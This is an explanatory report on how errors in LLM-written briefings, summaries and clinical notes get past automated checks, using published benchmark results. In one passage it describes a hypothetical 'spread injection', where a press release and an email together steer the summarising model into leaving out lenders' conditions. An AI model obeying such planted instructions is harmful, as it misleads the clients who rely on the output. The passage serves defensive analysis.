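# Errors in LLM-written information that pass automated checks, and what human review catches

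## What do automated checks look at, and what can they not see?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations use LLMs to summarise documents, extract figures from them, draft letters and write reports. Some of the results contain errors, such as a figure that differs from the source, a claim with no source, or the omission of a fact the reader needed. Having a person compare every output with everything the model read would use up much of the time the model saved, so many organisations use automated checks. An automated check is any test that a program or a model applies to an input or output before a person relies on the output.

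The simplest automated checks are a few lines of code that confirm that a date field contains a date. The most elaborate use a second language model to compare the draft with its sources. Both catch errors, but both miss some kinds of error however carefully engineers tune them. The kinds they miss depend on what each check compares.

### From source to reader

A hypothetical service sends its clients 1,000 one-page company briefings a week. For each company, a program gathers filings, news articles and emails, and input filters scan this material for hostile text. An LLM receives the material that passes and an instruction to write the briefing, then produces a draft. Output checks test the draft, and if it fails, it goes back to the model or to a person. A human reviewer reads some or all of the drafts that pass. The client then receives the briefing, usually without the sources.

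In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) sorted the failures of these systems into fifteen kinds, many of which produce no error signal. Unlike a crash, which leaves a message in a log, an invented fact passes to the next program as ordinary data. If it is worded confidently, people and validating software tend not to verify it. Vinay built the list from earlier literature and did not count how often each failure happens.

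### What each kind of check compares with what

Format and schema tests check whether an output has the required structure. Many systems ask the model for JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields, and a schema lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Some providers now guarantee that the output will match the schema. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a response will always fit the developer's schema, with no required field missing and no value from outside a permitted list. The guarantee does not cover whether the values are correct, so a revenue field could still hold the wrong figure.

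Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then checked whether each response fitted the schema and compared every field with a verified answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema in 99.3% of its responses. It got 79.8% of individual values exactly right, and every value right in 46.9% of its responses. The best score for values by any model was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from document images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one example, a model filled an occupation field with "American country music artist", which any schema validator would accept, but the source supported only "country music artist".

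These scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Singh and colleagues counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and gave zero for correct items in the wrong order. They also ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, and their company entered its own model. But the gap between structure and value scores is too wide for strict marking to explain all of it. Tenckhoff and colleagues (2026) also scored structure and values separately in *LLMStructBench*, and found wrong values in structurally valid output.

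Arithmetic rules compare the figures in a document with one another. The best-known examples come from XBRL, a standard for tagging company accounts so that software can read them. According to XBRL International, validation software flags a report whose values do not add up as defined in the taxonomy, the dictionary of tags. One rule from XBRL US requires a total such as operating income to equal the sum of its components. A rule like this will catch a mistyped digit in one line of an income statement. It cannot check a briefing that quotes only revenue, because there is no sum to test. It also misses errors that preserve the sum, such as a table in which every figure is a thousand times too large.

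Similarity checks compare the output with the sources as wholes. The crude version counts shared words. The more common one uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from passages of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a typical score of this type:

score = 1 − max cos(φ(r), φ(d))

Here r is the response, d is a source document, and φ turns a text into its embedding. The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The maximum is the cosine for the source that the response most resembles. A low score means that the response is about the same thing as at least one source, in similar terms.

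Developers train entailment models on pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that one follows from the other. In the version that Sinha tested, the program finds the document that best supports each sentence of the response, then scores the whole response by its least-supported sentence. It only checks the response against the sources, not the reverse.

An LLM judge is a second language model prompted to read an output, usually alongside its source, and flag or score problems. It is the most flexible kind of check because the operator can request any comparison they can describe, but nobody can state exactly which comparison the judge carries out. For example, a judge prompted with "Is every claim supported by the source?" may happen to mention a fact the output omits, although it was only asked about the claims the output makes.

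Two other kinds of check do not compare a single output with its sources. Input filters guard against prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that makes it follow instructions its user did not give. Vinay traces the weakness to systems that simply join untrusted text onto the prompt. A filter compares incoming text with the patterns of known attacks, commonly one document at a time. Monitors track averages over time, such as the mean length of this week's briefings or the share that failed a test, and raise an alarm when an average moves too far from a baseline. They do not assess individual pages. Vinay also says that when operators save money with weaker models or shortened inputs, users notice the drop in quality long before the monitors detect it, though the paper does not measure the delay.

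### Why a check finds only violations of the relation it tests

Each of these checks computes a quantity f(y, x) from an output y and a reference x, which may be a schema, a set of sources or last month's average. The verdict depends only on f(y, x).

A correct briefing y and a copy y′ that contains an error get the same verdict at any threshold if f(y, x) = f(y′, x). If the two values are close but not equal, a threshold low enough to catch most of the bad briefings will also flag most of the good ones. So a check can find an error only where the error changes the relation that the check tests.

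Adding another check helps only if it computes something that the error changes. Ten schema tests, for example, catch no more wrong revenue figures than one does. A check that compares text with a reference also misses errors in the reference itself, so a briefing that accurately repeats a mistaken news article will pass a test of faithfulness to that article.

Sinha's experiments illustrate the argument. One test set contained seeded errors, which are errors planted on purpose to count how many a check finds. These were wrong answers made by swapping the answers to different questions. On a score that combined similarity with entailment, the wrong answers averaged 0.493 and the right ones 0.110, with no overlap, and the check caught 95.8% of the errors with no false alarms. Another set, HaluEval, contained wrong answers written by ChatGPT, and the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. A threshold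 that caught 94.5% of these wrong answers also flagged every right answer. When Sinha read thirty of the HaluEval examples by hand, 87% of the errors were subtle rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source. The swapped answers were much too easy to catch, so the check's results on them didn't carry over to HaluEval.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and escape rate

Three rates describe how well a check performs. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of errors that a check or reviewer finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a check or reviewer flags. The escape rate is the share of delivered outputs that still contain an error after every check and review.

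Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 briefings contain an error and 900 are sound. The table applies the rates Sinha measured on HaluEval to these briefings for three checks: OpenAI's large embedding model, a combination of entailment models, and an LLM judge running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Check | Erroneous briefings flagged (of 100) | Sound briefings flagged (of 900) | All flagged | Share of flagged briefings with an error |
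|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 95 | 900 | 995 | 9.5% |
| Entailment models | 93 | 513 | 606 | 15.3% |
| LLM judge | 67 | 63 | 130 | 51.5% |

The embedding check catches more errors than the judge, but it is useless because it also flags all 900 sound briefings. A reviewer who works through its 995 alarms will find an error in 9.5% of them, slightly less often than if they had picked briefings at random. The judge misses a third of the errors, but about half of its alarms are real. Its advantage doesn't come only from flagging fewer briefings. Sinha estimated that an embedding check adjusted to match the judge's 67% catch rate would still flag about 78% of sound answers.

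The table's figures are illustrative and don't reflect current performance. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. The uncertainty range for its 7% false-alarm rate is 3.4% to 13.7%, or about 31 to 123 sound briefings wrongly flagged. The same arithmetic applies to newer judges.

If reviewers correct every flagged briefing perfectly and the service then delivers all 1,000, 33 faulty briefings go out with the judge, an escape rate of 3.3%. With the embedding check, only 5 go out, but reviewers have to read nearly every briefing, so the check saves them almost no reading. The escape rate also depends on the quality of the drafts. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 had an error, the same judge would miss about 3 of them, and roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. An operator can't calculate any of these figures from the logs alone, because the logs don't record which errors escaped.

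Companies that sell automated checks do not always report both rates a buyer needs, which are how often the check catches errors and how often it raises false alarms. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations, writes in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It says only that the false alarm rate "is higher", since the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online. That could mean 2% or 60%, so a buyer cannot tell how much work the false alarms would create.

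### Four faults in a thousand briefings

Back at the briefing service, four things go wrong, and every check passes all of them.

A company's filing gives revenue of $400 million, but its briefing gives $408 million, which is 2% too high. Automated checks can miss this error because the field correctly contains a number, the figure isn't part of a sum that could be checked, and the sentence around it nearly matches the one in the filing. This is an example of added or altered content, which is an error present in the text, such as a wrong figure or an invented claim.

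A second briefing leaves out a lawsuit that the company's filing describes. Everything in the briefing is true and has a source. The fault is an omission, which is information that the source establishes and the output should include but doesn't.

The third fault appears only across multiple briefings. Over several months, the service goes from calling some companies' results "steady" to calling them "solid" and then "strong", though the results stay much the same. This is a tone shift, which changes a text's attitude, emphasis or certainty without changing the stated facts. The service's monitor compares each week only with the weeks just before it, and no single change is large enough to trigger an alert.

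The fourth begins in the sources, with a spread injection, which is a prompt injection split across several inputs that each look harmless alone. A company's press release ends with a request that anyone summarising it follow the style note from investor relations. An email in the same bundle contains the note, with instructions to lead with the refinancing and leave loan conditions to the filing. Either text alone could be ordinary corporate fussiness, but together they cause the model to omit the lenders' conditions, which the client most needed to know.

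That all four pass is a stipulation of the example. How often real checks miss errors like these is a matter for measurement.

### How often such errors reach readers

The 2026 surveys on this question come from software companies with a commercial interest in the results, and they record what people believe rather than audited errors. Workiva, which sells reporting software, polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals. In its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had reached outsiders or the board, while 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review. Macabacus, whose software checks financial models and documents, surveyed its own users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% believed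 an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and that 46% of that group answered "probably, but no one noticed". The company's announcement, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), does not give the number of respondents. Neither survey yields an escape rate, because both count a firm with one bad page the same as a firm with a thousand.

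Lagonsin (2026) soon reported the reverse of the Workiva finding in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, writing that audits had detected the mistakes "before they reached" outsiders or board members. Nothing suggests that an AI wrote the article, but a check that compared its two percentages with Workiva's would have found both correct.

A better-documented case dates from June 2026, when GPTZero examined a report on AI agents that the accounting firm KPMG had published the previous October. GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, and that about half of the claims resting on those citations appeared invented or misattributed. Many of the sources did exist and were on roughly the right subject. For a passage on an Austrian electricity company that supposedly ran household appliances with AI agents, the nearest match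 was a press release about the company's investment in a Swedish start-up. GPTZero had a product to promote, but the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder (*KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*). KPMG withdrew the report and told City AM that it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated some of the claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing the report.

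## Why do small numerical errors pass?

In the briefing that gave a company's revenue as $408 million instead of $400 million, the sentence with the error read normally. Wrong figures in LLM output usually look this ordinary because most of them come from the source. The model has either taken a real figure from the wrong place or changed one slightly.

### How wrong figures arise

A quarterly report gives several figures for the same item. A revenue row may show this quarter, the same quarter last year, and the year to date for both years, while the unit appears once, at the top of the table. To report one figure, a model has to choose the right row, column, unit and company, and sometimes round the figure or divide it by another. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of LLMs on filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has separate categories for mistakes at these steps, including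 the wrong fiscal period, the wrong unit, the wrong company and the wrong formula applied to the right values.

The table gives examples for an invented company. Its filing reports third-quarter revenue of $400 million, up from $375 million a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months was $1,149 million, and third-quarter operating profit was $60 million.

| Slip | Correct figure | Figure in the draft | What the model did |
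|---|---|---|---|
| Stale period | $400 million | $375 million | Read last year's column |
| Wrong company | $400 million | $412 million | Took a competitor's revenue from a news article |
| Year to date for a quarter | $400 million | $1,149 million | Read the nine-month column |
| Swapped digits | $1,149 million | $1,194 million | Exchanged the last two digits |
| Wrong unit | $400 million | $400,000 | Read 400,000 as dollars in a table printed in thousands |
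| Rounding twice | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | Rounded 1.149 to 1.15, then to 1.2 |
| Wrong denominator | 15% operating margin | 16% operating margin | Divided $60 million by last year's revenue |

Each wrong figure is well formed and would be believable for some company, so a reader without the filing has little reason to doubt it.

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured which errors are common in small open models. Ten models answered 1,000 questions about 90 filings from 45 large US companies. For every figure, the model had to name the page and copy out the text that contained it, and a program checked that the text was on the page and the figure was in the text. Across the ten models, 944 answers gave a wrong value and still passed. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong; 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were a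 different item. One model, asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025, answered −2,874. The correct figure, 3,145, was next to it on the line the model quoted. The grading code sorted these errors by fixed rules, and Nandula did not carry out a planned manual review of the sorting.

Larger models seldom miscopy digits. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are programs in which a model searches, extracts, calculates and writes in separate steps. The agents were built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and answered 540 questions about SEC filings. The digits and arithmetic matched the source the agent cited for 95.2% to 99.0% of the figures that could be scored. Some of those figures were still wrong answers. DeepSeek gave a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end figure, 7,832 instead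 of 9,227. Claude read a column of executives' deferred pay as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as $0.54 million.

Small numerical errors may remain after better retrieval has removed larger ones. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about filings, reports that numerical precision accounted for 15% of the system's remaining errors on one test and none of the errors made by the simpler systems it replaced. But only about 26 errors remained, so 15% is roughly four answers.

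### One wrong figure, check by check

Zhu and colleagues recorded a 1.3% error in which Claude reported ExxonMobil's current debt as $4,892 million instead of $4,955 million. The lower number is the filing's figure for long-term debt due within one year, which is a narrower item.

The debt figure of 4,892 would pass schema tests, arithmetic rules, similarity scores and monitors, as the $408 million did, if the briefing quoted no other debt figure. It would also pass a search of the filing, because that number appears there.

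An entailment model or an LLM judge has a real chance of catching the error if it receives the right passage and distinguishes "long-term debt due within one year" from "current debt". A rule that compared the draft with the correct value would catch the error with a 1% tolerance but pass it with a 2% tolerance. However, that rule needs the correct value, and a program that could reliably fetch that value could have put it in the briefing.

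### What a tolerance lets through

Operators allow small differences because correct drafts round their figures. The usual rule accepts a figure a against a reference b when

|a − b| ≤ τ × |b|

where τ is the tolerance. With τ at 1% and a true revenue of $400 million, the rule accepts anything from $396 million to $404 million. It catches the $408 million in the briefing, but at 2% it would not. For a company with assets of $137 billion, a 1% tolerance passes errors of up to $1.37 billion.

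A percentage is also a poor description of rounding. If the filing gives $1,149 million, a draft that says "$1.1 billion" is correct and differs by 4.3%, so a 1% rule flags it. A draft that says "$1,140 million" is wrong and differs by 0.8%, so the same rule passes it. A rule based on the draft's own precision gets both cases right. It accepts a figure only if the source value rounds to it at the number of decimals the draft shows:

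|a − b| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

Here d is the number of decimals in a, and both values are in the draft's unit. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to match figures in AI-written research papers with the files behind them. The rule allows larger errors when the draft is less precise, so "$1 billion" would match anything from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion.

Some checks also ignore whether a number is positive or negative. Nandula did not grade signs because companies print negative values inconsistently, and the check of digits and arithmetic in *NumTrace* ignores them too. Of 350 changes that passed the *NumTrace* check and had a stated direction, 20 had the wrong direction, such as a rise where the filing showed a fall. A separate test of each figure's meaning caught all 20.

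When an LLM does the judging, the tolerance for numerical errors may be a phrase in its prompt. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), a Llama 3.3 judge rejected claims that involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow "minor rounding differences". That phrase doesn't specify how large a difference is allowed, so an operator who writes such a prompt has to test the judge with deliberate errors of different sizes to find out what it accepts.

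### How little similarity scores move

An embedding represents a whole sentence, mostly its subject and wording. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each came with two answers that differed only in the figure, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model scored a point when the right answer's embedding was closer to the question's. The models averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. The researchers also put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and compared the sentences for neighbouring numbers, such as 400 and 401. The similarities clustered near 1, the score for identical texts, but did not when the researchers compared the numbers alone.

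Newer models still have this problem. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models on physical quantities, checking, for instance, whether "2 meters" scored closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models ordered such pairs correctly 68% of the time on average, and the best reached 75%. Shared characters explained many of the mistakes. For example, two popular models scored 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. Equal quantities in different units often had similarity scores well below 1, so correctly converting a figure to another unit can change the score more than getting the figure wrong. Opitz and Michail also trained a small model to pick out the parts of the embedding that carried numerical information, but this improved the ordering only slightly.

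Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a similarity check in a production system. The check was meant to flag a rewritten instruction when its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias ran 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the check caught none of them. Their cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. In the held-out test texts, edits that changed a quantity or unit scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did in about 93% of comparisons. A wrong quantity changes only one word, far fewer than a faithful rewrite does. Frias's test sets were small and came from one project, so the 93% is a rough figure, but the result fits what Deng and colleagues found with far more text.

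### Checks that read the figure against its evidence

Entailment models and LLM judges, which read the claim and the evidence together, do much better. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) took true claims from a fact-checking collection, changed the numbers to make the claims false, and supplied the right evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro recognised 74.0% of the altered claims as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.9%. Those averages include claims whose numbers were replaced with "#" symbols, and the models mostly accepted these. When the edit substituted a different value or range, GPT-5.4 Pro caught between 86% and 93% of the altered claims. It also rejected about 22% of the original true claims.

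Training strongly affects how well such a check works. Aarnes and Setty trained an 8-billion-parameter model on unaltered claims, and it accepted 96% of the true claims but caught under 9% of the altered ones. When the training also included altered claims, the same kind of model caught 97.7% of them. The altered claims in the test were made with the same kinds of edits as those in training, and many of the edits were large. In the paper's example, an unemployment rate of 3.5% becomes "six percent".

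Small numerical errors are harder for automated checks to catch than large ones. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that checks individual financial claims against evidence, and reports a catch rate of 71.4% on 50 claims whose figures were within 5% of the correct value. Most of the errors it missed were differences of 0.3 percentage points or less, or currency amounts within 2%. Explicit numerical thresholds caught 89% of the small errors but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. The paper recommends that people verify every figure for decisions where a small error has serious consequences.

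### FinVerBench: rules and judges on errors of known size

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested arithmetic rules and LLM judges on financial statements with deliberately inserted errors. Panda used annual filings from 43 large US companies to assemble a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement for each company that agreed with one another, then made copies in which one figure was 0.5% to 20% too high or too low. This produced 43 clean sets and 1,942 with an error.

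A program checked 15 relationships, for instance that assets equal liabilities plus equity and that net income is the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement.

| Tolerance | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.5% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 10% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

The program raised no false alarms at any tolerance, partly because Panda kept only rules that hold exactly in the clean statements and calculated some missing entries to fit those rules.

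At the tightest tolerance, whether the program caught an error depended on whether a rule included the altered figure, and hardly on the size of the error. The program caught all 738 errors that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14.2% of the inconsistencies between years. At looser tolerances, it also missed small errors in figures that a rule covered.

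Panda also tried 30 rules instead of 15. They caught every error but also flagged every error-free set of statements. Some of the added rules didn't fit the data. One compared capital spending with all the cash a company used for investing, but the extracted data left out acquisitions and other investments, so correct statements could fail this check by more than 1,000%.

One might expect an LLM judge to know that a simplified statement leaves things out. Panda tested 14 models on a smaller sample of 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with errors. The prompt listed relationships to check and included an instruction to ignore differences of one rounding unit.

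| Checker | Errors caught (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rules, 0.01% tolerance | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 each | 43 each |

Nine of the 14 models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements, so their high catch rates don't show that they can tell bad statements from clean ones. Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 came from real but harmless gaps, not from bad arithmetic. On Cisco's statements, the model added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was in current assets that the simplified statement did not list.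 The prompt may have encouraged this, since it presented simplified subtotals as things to check. Panda wrote a version of the prompt that warns about unlisted items but did not compare the models on it.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only well-calibrated model, but a flaw in the test inflated its catch rate. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited such decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures as they would be in a real statement, the model's catch rate fell from 100% to 79.0%, still with no false alarms.

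The sample has only 105 items, and the main comparison used one prompt. A model that flagged none of the 43 clean statements could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%. The models are also older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Zhu and colleagues tested. Newer models were not always better calibrated among these models, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came after Sonnet 4 and flagged everything. An operator who changes a judge's model therefore has to measure its false alarms again, on clean documents and with the prompt in use.

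### Source tracing, recomputation and totals

The most dependable checks on figures rely as little as possible on a model's judgement. The first is to record the source of each figure, down to the table cell, and have a program compare the figure with that source. This catches invented figures, swapped digits and most rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes running the comparison when the figure is displayed, so that no later step can alter it after the check. The program marks a number "verified" only if it has linked the number to an authoritative source entry and the number passes fixed tests.

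A record of where a number came from is much better evidence than a match somewhere in the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A test that checked only whether the number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

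Their own checker also compares labels. It finds each file entry that rounds to the claimed number, then scores the overlap between C, the set of words around the claim, and E, the set of words in the entry's labels:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Next, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are numbers slightly above and below the claimed one. It certifies the claim only if the claimed number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. In one paper, the number 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the claim. Human annotators agreed that the paper had used the number wrongly.

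Annotators found that 78 of the 85 claims the checker certified (92%) were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of claims, and somebody still has to look up the rest, most of which were also traceable. An LLM given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

Showing where a number came from also saves work for the person checking it. PROVE, a system for checking clinical trial reports, shows the observed value, the expected value and, where available, the source table cell, according to *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026).

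Derived figures, such as margins and growth rates, have no source cell of their own, but a program can calculate them from traced inputs. For the agents in *NumTrace*, the model chose the inputs and the formula, and ordinary code did the arithmetic. This prevents calculation errors but not a bad choice of formula. For example, code can correctly divide $60 million by $375 million and report an operating margin of 16%, even if the model should have used a different formula.

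Checking totals doesn't require a model. It works wherever a draft reproduces a full table or gives the same figure in two places, as the 738 broken links in FinVerBench show. The size of a mismatch can also suggest its cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a total that is off by 45 may include a 1,194 that should be 1,149.

Sending failed answers back to the model is less safe. Nandula let each model try again after the program rejected an answer. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and it rose significantly for four of the ten models. On the second attempt, a model could satisfy the program by finding a line that contained its wrong figure. Turning on step-by-step reasoning worked better, reducing the wrong answers that passed in all five ranked models that offered it. In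 one model they fell from 36 per 1,000 to 16. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

### The right figure for the wrong thing

A figure can match its source cell exactly, pass recomputation and fit every total, yet still be described incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues call this "right number, wrong account". They asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which the filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645.

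Such errors made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing figures. The share is this high partly because the researchers counted wrong units and correct calculations on the wrong inputs as errors of this type. Without those calculations, the share is 54% to 72%. Such errors appeared in 5.3% of all scorable figures from GPT-6 Astra, 6.2% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.9% from DeepSeek. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample of the scorer's results found that about a fifth of the figures it had failed for their meaning were correct, and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong.

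The error rate depends heavily on the kind of document. It was between 0.7% and 5.4% on ordinary financial statements, and between 17.3% and 34.3% on the quarterly reports in which investment managers list their holdings. When the question concerned a whole group of managers, more than half of the figures were for the wrong item. Even a comparison with the correct answer would have missed 37 of the 394 errors, because the wrong item had the same value as the right one. Most of these were balances from the wrong period.

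Nandula suggests making the model quote the column heading and the statement of units along with the figure, so that a program can check the figure against them. That should help with the Bank of America error, where the heading would have shown the period. It would not help when the page omits the rule needed to interpret a number. For example, managers' holdings reports filed before 3 January 2023 give values in thousands of dollars, and later ones give them in dollars. A program needs the filing date and the rule to read either correctly.

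## Why do automated checks miss what has been left out?

A check could compare the wrong revenue figure of $408 million with the filing because the figure was written in the briefing. Another briefing left out the lawsuit, so it has no statement about the lawsuit to compare. A program that checks each sentence of that briefing against the filing will find support for all of them and report no problem.

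Sinha's entailment check, which scores a response by its least-supported sentence, works this way. For an output y and a source x:

faithfulness(y, x) = minimum, over claims c in y, of support(c, x)

Here support(c, x) is the estimated probability that the source backs the claim. The score is the lowest support value among the claims, so deleting a claim either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. Leaving the lawsuit out of the briefing therefore can't lower its score.

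A check for completeness has to start from the source:

completeness(y, x) = minimum, over facts k in K(x), of presence(k, y)

For a source x, K(x) is the list of facts that the output y should contain, and presence(k, y) is 1 if y contains the fact k and 0 if it doesn't. Sources don't come with such a list. An LLM judge asked "Is anything missing?" has to work out the list itself, and it may not do so.

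What counts as an omission depends on the reader. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine 192 Llama 3.3 summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. At least one whole turn of the conversation was missing from 29.7% of the summaries. At least one detail was missing from 73.4%, though the researchers call this standard unrealistic. An operator could therefore report very different omission rates for the same summaries, depending on whether it counted missing turns or missing details.

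### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find missing text when nobody had to decide what mattered. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to software code). They then gave each model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines, which a short conventional program can do.

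The 14 models did poorly at identifying lines that had been deleted from a text. Each score combines the share of deleted lines a model found with the share of its listed lines that had actually been deleted, so a model that listed the whole original would score low. Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning had the best average, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% at finding the insertions, compared with between 30.2% and 73.5% at finding deletions.

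Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism an LLM uses to relate each part of a text to the others. At each position, the model computes weights for other positions and draws information mostly from those with high weights. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no positions in the edited version that can receive weight. To test this explanation, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

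This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where lines were missing and how many. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on pull requests.

Newer models still have trouble with the deletion task. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku and described their performance as "far from ceiling". In pull requests, the same models found inserted lines almost perfectly. Stray spaces inside words, which scanning software often introduces, made deletions in contracts and maths problems harder to find.

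Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is worrying for anyone checking drafts, because a draft may lack just one important fact. The checker also has no complete version of the draft to compare it with, only sources that express the same facts in other words.

### Clinical notes with one known error

AI scribes draft clinical notes from recordings of medical consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether an LLM judge can detect such omissions by reading the transcript and the note.

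The researchers needed notes that were certain to lack a particular fact. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes the researchers audited differed materially from their transcripts, on average 7 to 11 times per note. They therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model read each transcript without the note and listed the facts, with a supporting quotation for each, and three further model calls audited the list. In a test on consultations whose facts people had already written down, this process recovered 646 of 650 facts.

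The researchers then corrected each clinician's note to match its fact sheet and made copies of this clean note with one error each. Some copies lacked a fact, and others contained an added or altered statement. Removing a fact was difficult because the clean notes stated about a third of their facts more than once. Models from different families checked each edit, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed.

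The finished set has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, including 293 with an omission, plus 112 clean notes. All the consultations were simulated or scripted.

The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin:

paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

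A judge that gives both notes the same score every time gets 0.5, as does one that guesses at random. This test measures the most a judge could achieve, because an operator checking a real note has no clean version to compare it with.

Fox and colleagues built eight judges from three choices: whether to check faithfulness alone or completeness too, whether to ask for a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. The judges' paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows the share of individual notes that four of the eight judges each flagged.

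| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness, score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

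Telling the yes/no judge to check completeness made it more likely to flag any note. It flagged four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many clean notes. Physicians in a separate study, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

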